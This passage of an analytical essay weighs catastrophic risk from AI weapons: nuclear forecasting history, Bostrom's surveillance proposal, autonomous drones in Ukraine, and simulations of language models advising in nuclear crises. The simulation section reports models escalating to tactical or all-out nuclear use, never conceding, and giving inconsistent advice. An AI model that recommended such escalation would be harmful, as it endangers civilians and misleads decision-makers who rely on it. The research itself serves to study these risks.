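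In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960), Snow told scientists that either governments would accept limits on nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, or the arms race would accelerate. If it did, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would go off within ten years at most. He called this a certainty because if enough states make enough of these weapons, some will explode "through accident, or folly, or madness".

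Snow was right that China would get the bomb, which it first tested in 1964. But no nuclear weapon has gone off since 1945 except in tests, even though the arms race that was supposed to make an explosion certain continued until there were some 70,000 warheads in the world. One could argue that his condition, a continuing arms race, was not quite met, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground, but they went on testing underground.

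Snow's mistake was to set a ten-year deadline, since an explosion can be almost certain eventually and still be centuries away. A 95% chance of an explosion within ten years implies a yearly chance of about 26%. At that rate, the probability of getting from 1960 to 2026 without one would be less than three in a billion.

Forecasts about the spread of weapons were more accurate. The Spectator reported that after Hiroshima the atomic scientists assumed both halves of the world would own large numbers of bombs within fifteen years, perhaps less. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, and by 1960 both superpowers had more than a thousand. Baldwin was also right that bombers would reach their targets, and Snow was right about China. All of them were better at predicting what weapons states would have than what would happen as a result. On this record, the 2015 open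 letter's prediction that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" deserves more confidence than any prediction that civilisation will not survive them.

A few famous speeches make a poor sample, though, and experts have also erred in the other direction, as Rutherford did. A warning can also help prevent what it predicts, so a failed forecast was not necessarily foolish. Fear of nuclear war, for example, was one of the reasons for the 1963 agreement.

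### What survival since 1945 shows

The absence of nuclear war is more reassuring if it has identifiable causes than if it was luck. One cause is that bomb material is hard to make. Treaties and other efforts against proliferation have also helped, and Bostrom counted only nine nuclear states in 2019. Another cause is deterrence. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the superpowers' relationship became more stable by the mid-1960s, when each could retaliate after any attack. But deterrence cannot be the whole explanation, because nuclear states have also lost wars to opponents who had no bomb, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. A norm against using the weapons probably played some part. Bostrom notes that the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of nuclear war was very low throughout.

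The case that luck has prevented nuclear war rests on near misses. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were already high because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm, although he later said that he had been far from sure. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

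It is hard to say how near a miss this was. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion if he had passed the warning on. But the safeguard that worked that night was one man's judgment, and a different officer might have trusted the instruments.

This uncertainty affects all estimates of how much luck was involved in avoiding nuclear war. If each of ten such incidents had a 5% chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was about 60%, but if each had a 0.5% chance, it was about 95%. Bostrom cites one study of near misses that puts the probability of avoiding a war between the superpowers below 50%, and he reports that John F. Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis alone had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. Waltz and Mueller would presumably assign much lower probabilities,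 and the record of near misses cannot settle the disagreement because none of them ended in war.

A further problem with learning from survival is that only survivors can do it. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is either 0.1% or 2%, and someone considered the two equally likely in 1949, when the Soviet Union got the bomb. The chance of 77 years without nuclear war is 93% at the lower rate and 21% at the higher one. By ordinary reasoning, this record should reduce the person's confidence in the higher rate from 50% to about 19%.

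If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anybody looking back in 2026 would see a record without one, whichever rate is correct. On this view, the record is not evidence for either rate, and confidence in the higher rate should stay at 50%.

Survivorship weakens the evidence but does not cancel it. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of many marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. A nuclear war would also probably have left some survivors. If it left half as many people to look back, someone who reasons as though they were picked at random from everyone who might be looking back should lower their confidence in the higher rate to about 27%.

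A single accidental nuclear explosion in one city would have left billions of witnesses, so the absence of any such explosion is good evidence that Snow's estimate was far too high. The record is more informative about small nuclear disasters than about large ones, which might have left no one to observe them. It cannot refute the Vulnerable World Hypothesis in either case, because the hypothesis says only that a black ball will turn up "at some point". Success with nuclear weapons also does not automatically carry over to AI weapons, because the argument's second premise is that AI weapons escape checks such as scarce materials.

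### A remedy that could itself be permanent

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks the first two, restricting technology and changing what people want, have only limited promise. That leaves extremely effective policing, which stops individuals before they act, and global governance that can restrain states.

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send a continuous feed to AI software, which passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. If this cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP. Bostrom adds that a new way to cause mass destruction might leave governments only hours or days to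 react, which is too little time to build the system, so it would have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby.

Such a system would itself be weaponized AI, and whoever controlled it could use it against dissidents as easily as against terrorists. Bostrom acknowledges this and calls a standby system "turnkey totalitarianism". He also writes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, the result could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

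The economist Bryan Caplan had made a similar point a decade earlier. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he argued that totalitarian regimes softened largely because new leaders could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A totalitarian world government would have no other society to compare itself with. On Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted his own warning that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for world government, so that unification would prove "the greater threat". He thought this worth studying but had never lost a night's sleep over it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet", because they would have nowhere to go.

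Caplan worries more about world government than about surveillance. He doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer, since such regimes were already good at suppressing ordinary dissidents and fell because of hidden sceptics at the top. A freedom tag could record what an official says to his colleagues, but it would not detect one who keeps his doubts to himself until he is in charge.

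Bostrom's definition of devastation makes the dilemma worse, because a black ball might kill 15% of humanity and leave the rest free to rebuild, whereas the regime that prevents it might never end. A remedy that removes a 10% chance of devastation but creates a 2% chance of permanent tyranny is worth adopting only if the tyranny would be less than five times as bad as the devastation. Many people would judge it to be much worse than that if civilisation could recover from the devastation. The case for the remedy is far stronger if the black ball would itself destroy humanity's future.

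Bostrom says almost nothing about how to weigh these risks. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, and says his argument gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, a reason that other considerations might outweigh. He suggests technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system. He also argues that a well-intentioned project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, if governments would otherwise rush into a cruder one after losing a city. This may be true, but only if the people in charge stay well-intentioned or the safeguards still work when they don't.

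Critics disagree about how far Bostrom recommends any of this. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that vaccines or protective equipment could provide some of the protection that Bostrom expects from surveillance. When a reader replied that the essay exaggerated his recommendations, its author pointed to the policy summary in Bostrom's paper, which says that a general capacity to deal with easy mass killing "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance. That sentence says what complete protection would require, not that it would be worthwhile, but a policymaker who reads only the summary could easily miss the difference.

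Bostrom's Panopticon may be irrelevant to AI weapons. If drone swarms are a Type 2a vulnerability, the danger comes from governments, and surveillance of citizens does little to restrain the governments that run it. Bostrom concedes that stronger domestic control could even make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. By his classification, the remedy for AI weapons is therefore global governance, the half of his proposal that Caplan fears more.

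Bostrom asks only for a reliable way to settle disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unresolved, which need not be a world government. He mentions the Montreal Protocol, under which states successfully dealt with the depletion of the ozone layer. But he accepts that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single superpower dominant enough to impose its will on everyone else would also be enough. That is very close to one of the routes to lasting tyranny that Amodei describes.

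## Whether AI weapons differ in kind from earlier weapons

Most new weapons differ from older ones only in degree, for example by flying further, costing less or hitting harder. In this section, a weapon differs in kind if it defeats a check that the control of earlier weapons depended on. Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes" would differ in kind from real nuclear weapons because they would not need the scarce material that has kept real ones in few hands.

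Whether AI weapons differ in kind from earlier weapons depends on whether they remove a check that limited those weapons, not on the size of the change. If only poverty keeps a militia from buying a weapon, a fall in price from $10,000 to $10 removes a check. The answer also depends on the earlier weapon chosen for comparison. Rifles need no scarce material and nobody has stopped their spread, but each one needs a person to aim it. A nuclear arsenal takes very few people to fire, but few states can build one. People who consider AI weapons a new kind of weapon think, roughly, that they could become as widely available as rifles and as deadly as nuclear weapons.

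Those who argue that AI weapons differ in kind from earlier weapons point to five features. The weapons could kill on a large scale with few personnel, their software is cheap to copy, they need no scarce material, nobody can reliably tell them from civilian technology, and they improve quickly. It is hard to tell from news reports how far these features exist today rather than only in forecasts, because the reports use "AI drone" for at least three different things.

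### Navigation, recognition and unsupervised attack

With autonomous navigation, software flies the drone, often only for the last stretch after a pilot has chosen the target. With target recognition, software picks out a tank or a truck in the camera image, usually for a person to confirm. In an unsupervised attack, nobody approves the target, and of the three only this kind of attack makes a drone an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

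Autonomous navigation is in regular use. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis, a small Ukrainian drone that dozens of units already fly. The pilot selected an old car moving along a dirt road and let go of the control stick when a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The drone then followed the car by itself, which it can do for the last 500 metres of a flight.

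CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) has the best figures on what this achieves. Autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so one or two drones could achieve what had taken eight or nine. The range of target recognition also rose, from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. The report relies on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have an interest in good numbers, and a hit within a "reasonable radius" could count as a success. Even so, these weaknesses are unlikely to account for all of such a large gain.

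These drones were still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about one for every 200 of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built. Nobody has published a reliable count since. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, claims in Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* that Ukrainian drones cause roughly 95% of Russian casualties at the front. That figure comes from one side in the war, and it doesn't measure autonomy, because people fly most of those drones.

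Evidence of unsupervised attacks is thinner and newer. In early 2025, Russia reportedly fielded a drone called the V2U that can choose and attack targets without an operator, according to Salon. Ukrainian analysts found that versions recovered late that year no longer carried the external communications equipment an operator would need. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* quotes the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar, who says the July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia is the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. Fedorov said the same month that Ukraine had used a drone that chose its own targets in occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Older claims are weaker. Ukraine reportedly sent fully autonomous quadcopters against Russian troops near Bakhmut in 2024, but other accounts suggest that operators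 had programmed them in advance.

In the Middle East, the best-documented use of AI is decision support, such as the Maven system in the Iran war. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) also cites Gaza as an example of AI's growing role in targeting. Both sides in Sudan's civil war use drones heavily, but these seem to be mostly remotely piloted aircraft and one-way drones flown to fixed coordinates. No reliable numbers exist for unsupervised attacks in any of these wars. Anews points out that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

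### A million drones in a container

The best-known argument for a difference in kind comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls presenting it to diplomats in Geneva in 2015. He argued that a weapon that carries no soldier and needs no pilot can be very small. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. Autonomous weapons by definition need no individual supervision, so their owner could launch them all at once. They would then be "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". Russell told Crowder (2017) that this follows automatically from autonomy "because you can launch as many as you want".

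The crucial step is the removal of the operator. Suppose an army has 1,000 drone pilots who each fly three attacks an hour. A million attacks would take them 333 hours, or two weeks without sleep. A million autonomous drones could attack in the time of a single flight. Nor do the drones have to be very good. Russell notes that armies would accept a weapon that works 80% of the time, and that an attacker could send three instead of one. If their failures were independent, all three would fail in only 0.8% of cases. (A shared software fault would make that figure far too optimistic.)

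Nuclear weapons already let a few people kill a million, so swarms of AI weapons would be new in this respect only compared with weapons like rifles and artillery. Russell thinks swarms would be worse than nuclear weapons in two other ways. They could leave buildings intact and kill only selected people, such as all males aged 12 to 60 in a city or all members of a religious group. A conflict could also grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line. I think this second point is the strongest part of his case.

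The norm against using nuclear weapons sets a clear line, because everybody would know at once if one had gone off. There is no such line for an AI weapon that can kill any number of people, whether few or many.

The image of a million drones in one shipping container is less convincing. World Economic Forum (2022), which also uses it, acknowledges that full autonomy then required quadcopters about 50 centimetres across, and that weapons of a few centimetres would need special low-power chips with the AI built in. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each of a million drones would have roughly the space of two matchboxes. If the 50-centimetre drones were packed in boxes 15 centimetres high, about 1,800 would fit, and a million would fill some 560 containers. One large cargo ship could carry them all. Autonomous drones need no pilots, but people would still have to do most of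 the work of charging them, arming them and bringing them within range of their victims.

Size also limits which weapons the argument covers. Breaking Defense objects that automating a conventional war machine does not make it small or cheap enough to smuggle into a capital or build in a garage. Russell agrees about tanks, saying that a new one costs around $9 million and that there are far cheaper ways to destroy a city. His argument is therefore about small drones that kill people. Ukraine's output in 2024 suggests that a state could make a million of these, but Ukraine needed a national arms industry in wartime to reach that output.

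### Jamming, interceptors and supplies

A swarm also has to get past defences such as jamming, which drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone. Jamming is one of the main reasons so many piloted drones miss, and it has given the Russian and Ukrainian armies a motive to remove the pilot. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone lost its link but still struck what was probably a Russian tank, because a person had already selected the target and the software could finish the attack. Jammers can also block satellite navigation, but the drones at Zaporizhzhia carried stored images of the terrain to keep them on course. Both armies also avoid jamming while keeping a human in control, by steering drones through long, thin fibre-optic cables that jammers cannot affect.

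Interceptors work whether or not a drone has a radio link. In 2025 Ukraine's air force often reported stopping about 80% or more of the long-range drones Russia launched in a night, although its counts included jammed drones and decoys, and it had reason to report success. These percentages are weak evidence of how a defence would perform against a much larger attack. Even if defenders stopped 90% of a million drones, 100,000 would get through, and a defence that can stop 450 out of 500 might run out of ammunition long before it had stopped 900,000. Defenders can also automate. The software in the Lupynis already recognises flying objects, and Fedorov expects autonomous drones to eventually fight one another. A swarm would be most dangerous to people with no army to defend them, including people attacked by their own government.

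Supplies are a harder limit to overcome. Military Times' *Behind attacks on Ukrainian cities, Russia is building a drone empire* (2025) reports that Russia made 2.5 times as many drones in 2024 as in 2023, and that its production of long-range drones then grew fivefold in less than a year. This took factories, state money and a recruitment programme that reached into schools. A terrorist group has none of these, though a friendly state may supply it with drones. For example, CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* recounts that the Houthis in Yemen were the first to use Iran's Shahed drones, against Saudi Arabia in 2019.

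This limit does not apply to cyberattacks. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre said he expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI in cyberwarfare, because logistics do not slow it down. An attacker with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of a program without building anything. Russell's argument about scale therefore applies better to cyber agents than to drones, although a cyberattack seldom kills anyone directly.

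### Cheap copies and scarce chips

A weapon maker pays to develop software only once, so the software cost per weapon falls as production grows. A targeting program that cost $10 million to develop would add $1,000 to the price of each drone if 10,000 were built, but only $5 if 2 million were. Ukrainian engineers have reduced the development cost itself by adapting open-source vision software and training small models on small sets of images. Operators also need less training. According to CSIS, a soldier can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day.

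An AI weapon's software is much harder for an enemy to copy than for its maker. CSIS found that an adversary can replicate a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption slows down copying the software. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if AI weapons spread because code is easy to copy. A stolen or published program would spread quickly, but so would a published bomb design. Every copy of the program would also have the same weaknesses, so a new camouflage pattern that fooled one drone would fool all the others until somebody retrained them.

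The claim that AI weapons need no scarce material has held up well for small drones. Investigators have repeatedly found the Jetson Orin, a civilian robotics computer made by the American chip company Nvidia, in Russian weapons. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that it is not on sale in Russia but is available through resellers. Ukrainian intelligence found one in a cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports. Nvidia says it cannot track each device after the first sale. Since export controls did not keep the computer out of that missile, they are unlikely to keep it out of drones.

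Critics of the claim reply that advanced chips are also scarce, which is partly true. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Governments can put pressure on both. But this limits large systems much more than small ones. A drone needs one modest chip of a kind also used in warehouse robots. The data centres behind the AI that Amodei fears need huge numbers of the best chips, which are expensive and hard to buy secretly. That could prevent many groups from obtaining such AI, but it would not restrain a government that already had the chips.

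Drone parts might provide another chokepoint. China supplies about 80% of the world market in small drones and their components, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), and dominates the extraction of the rare earths they need. It has banned the sale of key parts to Ukraine. Ukraine still built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, so the ban did not stop production, though a stricter one might do more. The same source also raises the risk that China will tighten its export rules for others while selling more to Russia.

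### What an inspector could check

To verify an agreement on nuclear weapons, inspectors can weigh uranium, and analysts can count missile silos in satellite images. But a drone's software determines whether it needs human approval before it attacks, and nobody can see that software from outside.

The investigation at Zaporizhzhia shows that establishing whether a weapon is autonomous can depend heavily on luck. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times report, lists the evidence that the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group was transmitting. Some failed to explode, so experts could examine them and, because the computer was unencrypted, read which objects the software had learned to attack. All of this evidence became available only after an attack, and Russia could remove most of it from future drones by encrypting the computer and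 adding an antenna that does nothing.

Peacetime inspections would face a further difficulty, because a software change can make a supervised drone autonomous within a day. An inspector who finds a human-approval step in a drone's software therefore learns little about the software it will run later. The maker of one Ukrainian module, which guides a drone over its final 500 metres, advertises more advanced versions that it claims allow full autonomy.

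The boundary between civilian and military technology is also unclear. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, previously sold a million cameras that let people watch their pets and throw them treats. Kritski and Almeida add that AI's capabilities are difficult to measure and change very fast, so a treaty limiting them by name might soon be out of date.

An agreement could, however, limit things that inspectors can see. Russell, who spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test ban, took part in a 2019 meeting of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons that considered a minimum weight and explosive charge. These minimums would outlaw small anti-personnel drones but allow the major powers to keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. Inspectors could settle most cases by measuring and weighing the weapons, without examining their software. Russell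 warns that manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons and that a black market would probably emerge. Chemical weapons are also an encouraging precedent, because inspectors visit the factories even though many of the ingredients have civilian uses. Verification might therefore work for limits on the size and number of weapons, although it fails for a ban on autonomy itself.

### Fast improvement and slow adoption

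Drones improve quickly because their makers can change them between attacks. CSIS concludes from Russia's version of the Shahed that advantage depends less on starting with the best system than on being able to keep changing it in combat. If weapons improve faster than defences and laws, societies lose the time to respond that earlier generations relied on, such as the years in which Britain developed radar.

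But defenders improve too. Targeting software constantly needs new images because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. Aircraft also developed quickly during both world wars without becoming a different kind of weapon. Rapid development would overcome a check on these weapons only if one side gained a lead its rivals could never close. Nothing like that has happened in Ukraine, where each side has copied the other, usually within months.

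Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case for a difference of degree in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society as earlier technologies did. Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it and adopting those products, and he expects the effects to unfold over decades because each stage has speed limits. They propose resilience as the remedy. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society.

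The history of autonomous weapons partly fits this account. When Russell was preparing his 2015 talk, arms control campaigners told him that the weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". The roboticists were probably right about what engineers could build. Yet ten years later, Stepanenko (2025) could still title a paper *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, and the first documented civilian deaths came a year after that. Adoption took much longer than invention, but less time than the campaigners had expected.

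Military budgets also suggest a gradual process. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military AI fails a standard test for an arms race because states spend too little on it, and Scharre estimates that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget. But spending is a poor measure of a weapon when its computer costs a few hundred dollars. A state could equip a million drones with such computers for less than the price of a few warships.

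AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. It interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as arguing that safety concerns will keep people from using it for a long time, perhaps decades. That argument is weaker for an army that fears defeat than for a hospital. Azhnyuk told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, "we've lost". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers use talk of an arms race to discard long-established safety thresholds. But soldiers have their own reasons for caution. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself might go wrong and threaten friendly forces, and he expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term.

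Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. They also set out to describe the median of the outcomes they consider possible, which does not rule out a catastrophe from which civilisation could not recover, since that would lie at the far end of the range. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The reply may be right about that, but this is a weaker objection because it is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

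### The closest precedent

The table compares AI weapons with earlier ones on each of the five features.

| Feature | AI weapons | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Military aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killing with few personnel | Possible with small drones, after much preparation | Yes | Limited | Possible | No |
| Cheap to copy | Software yes, factories no | No | Partly | Yes, organisms multiply | No |
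| No scarce material | True of small drones, not of the largest AI systems | No | Mostly true | True | No |
| Hard to tell from civilian technology | Very hard | Partly, through nuclear power | Partly, through the chemical industry | Very hard | Fairly easy |
| Rapid improvement | Weeks or months | Years | Years | Years, perhaps less with new biotechnology | Years, faster in wartime |

Two of the five features, easy copying and rapid improvement, are differences of degree. Copying helps the maker more than the thief, and improvement helps the defence as well as the attack. Small drones need no scarce material, but this is not new, since rifles do not either. Killing without personnel remains a difference from other conventional weapons, mainly where the victims have no defences. The difficulty of verifying compliance also remains a difference, for any rule about what the software may do.

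Even these surviving features have a precedent in biological weapons, which need little rare material and are very hard to tell from civilian research. Russell hoped that governments would see the similarity, because Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 after concluding that they would reduce American security. But low military value is the check on earlier weapons that AI weapons most clearly lack. A disease can infect the army that releases it, and it infects children as readily as soldiers, so generals lost little when they gave up biological weapons. Small drones go where their owners send them, and the Ukrainian figures suggest that they work.

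## War, collapse and rebuilding

Armies keep using weapons that work, but small drones alone are unlikely to cause civilisation to collapse. Even if a very rich state killed 15% of humanity with them, the survivors would still have farms, power stations and governments. Military AI could more plausibly cause a collapse by helping to start a nuclear war, and other AI systems might help someone spread a disease or disable the networks that cities depend on. Even after such a collapse, several of the people who have studied the question most closely expect that survivors would rebuild.

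### Clashes faster than commanders

Suppose two states patrol a disputed border with armed drones that may return fire without human approval. One drone mistakes a flare for a missile and shoots, and the drones on the other side shoot back. If the drones exchange fire every 30 seconds and a commander needs ten minutes to find out what happened, 20 exchanges will take place before he can give a sensible order. If each exchange has a 5% chance of drawing in a larger force, the clash has a 64% chance of spreading in that time. If a person had to approve each exchange and needed ten minutes to do so, only one exchange would take place in the same period.

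Something similar has happened in financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9%, mostly within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's software paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. The exchange had the power to stop both buyers and sellers, and nobody has that power over two opposing armies.

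The border example stops well short of nuclear war, because a patrol drone can't order a nuclear strike. The danger is that leaders would learn of heavy losses that nobody had chosen to inflict, and would have little time to discover that the first shot was a mistake. That danger would be greatest if the drones threatened nuclear forces directly. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and destroyed several bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only mildly reassuring, because Russia still had its missiles and submarines, and it had time to assess its losses.

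### AI in nuclear command

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI could still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. For example, a president might personally order the use of nuclear weapons based on a software assessment that an attack was under way.

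According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), early-warning AI could give leaders more time to think by recognising patterns faster than people do, but it could also report an attack that isn't happening. Even a system that raised a false alarm in only one check out of a million would produce about one every two years if it checked for missiles once a minute. Real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false, so somebody has to be willing to doubt the alarms, as Petrov was in 1983. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI would have concluded, as he did, that the alarm was false, given that Soviet doctrine favoured immediate retaliation.

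Governments have some reasons to automate more than they have promised. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* reports the view that states will probably stay cautious, but that shorter decision times could push them towards automated systems. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when backed by an automated system, because people then have less control over whether to carry it out. A government might want its enemy to believe it has given up some of that control, and the easiest way to convince the enemy is to actually automate.

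Even an AI system that only gives advice could end up making the decisions in practice. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that officials overloaded with information may carry out an AI's proposals with little thought. It therefore matters what such systems would advise in a crisis, and researchers have begun to test this.

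### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first such tests, with models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, a single language model controlled eight fictional nations, which interacted for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models and three starting situations, one with no initial conflict. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers presented the simulation to the models as real by telling them that their actions would have real consequences.

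Payne's experiment, published in February 2026, used newer models and produced more alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both chose without seeing the other's action for that turn.

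In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. In 76% of games, a player at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule about accidents turned it into all-out war. Nuclear threats made opponents back down only about 25% of the time. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

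Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost to both rivals. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches against the other models. A tester who had tried only the open-ended games would have thought it safe. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

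The rules of the game probably explain some of the violence. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough gain wins the game outright. A model that made a concession while its opponent attacked would lose ground. Accidents occurred in 86% of Payne's games, but this follows mainly from the probability he chose, and nobody knows the real one. Each nuclear-level action has a 5–15% chance of becoming more severe than the player intended. If both players took such actions for ten turns, at 10% each time, the chance of at least one accident would be 88%.

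Jensen and colleagues asked models separate questions instead of simulating a crisis, and got a much less escalatory result. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, with real countries as the decision-makers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, although the models chose nuclear threats in 8–22%.

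A rate of 2% per answer is closer to a rate of 95% per game than it looks, because each game contains many answers. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one nuclear use. Counting by game therefore accounts for roughly half of the 95%, and the rest probably comes from Payne's rules, his scenarios and players provoking each other over many turns.

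The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants to use them as advisers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the escalation scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when they advised North Korea (31% of the time) than when they advised the United States (about 10%). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and the researchers do not call it bias.

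Other simulations have ended more peacefully. One, described on the defence website War on the Rocks, put two nuclear-armed states into a border crisis. Both sides found ways out in the first two rounds, in which the players set their own aims, although the people running the simulation had expected escalation. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most crises ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Because results vary this much, a figure for how often AI uses nuclear weapons means little without the rules of the simulation that produced it.

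### What the simulations can't show about leaders

None of these experiments measures what a president would do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about models rather than human behaviour. A real leader can phone the enemy, consult people who disagree, or delay. A real leader can also die in the war, and Payne thinks fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Payne suggests that the models may lack anything equivalent.

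People don't always show restraint in war games either. In 1983 an American game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that ruined the world. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked its participants and helped move US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Players know the war isn't real, so Proud Prophet may overstate how far leaders would escalate, just as Payne's games may. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to their questions, so their results cannot show whether the models are more warlike than people.

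A better test would examine how AI advice changes human decisions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* comes closer to this, since its crisis games used human players with at least ten years of experience in national security. For now, the simulations are good evidence that today's language models give inconsistent advice in a nuclear crisis, and that some will recommend extreme steps when the situation rewards such steps. They are much weaker evidence about the probability of nuclear war, which depends on how far governments rely on such advice.

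### Help for attackers

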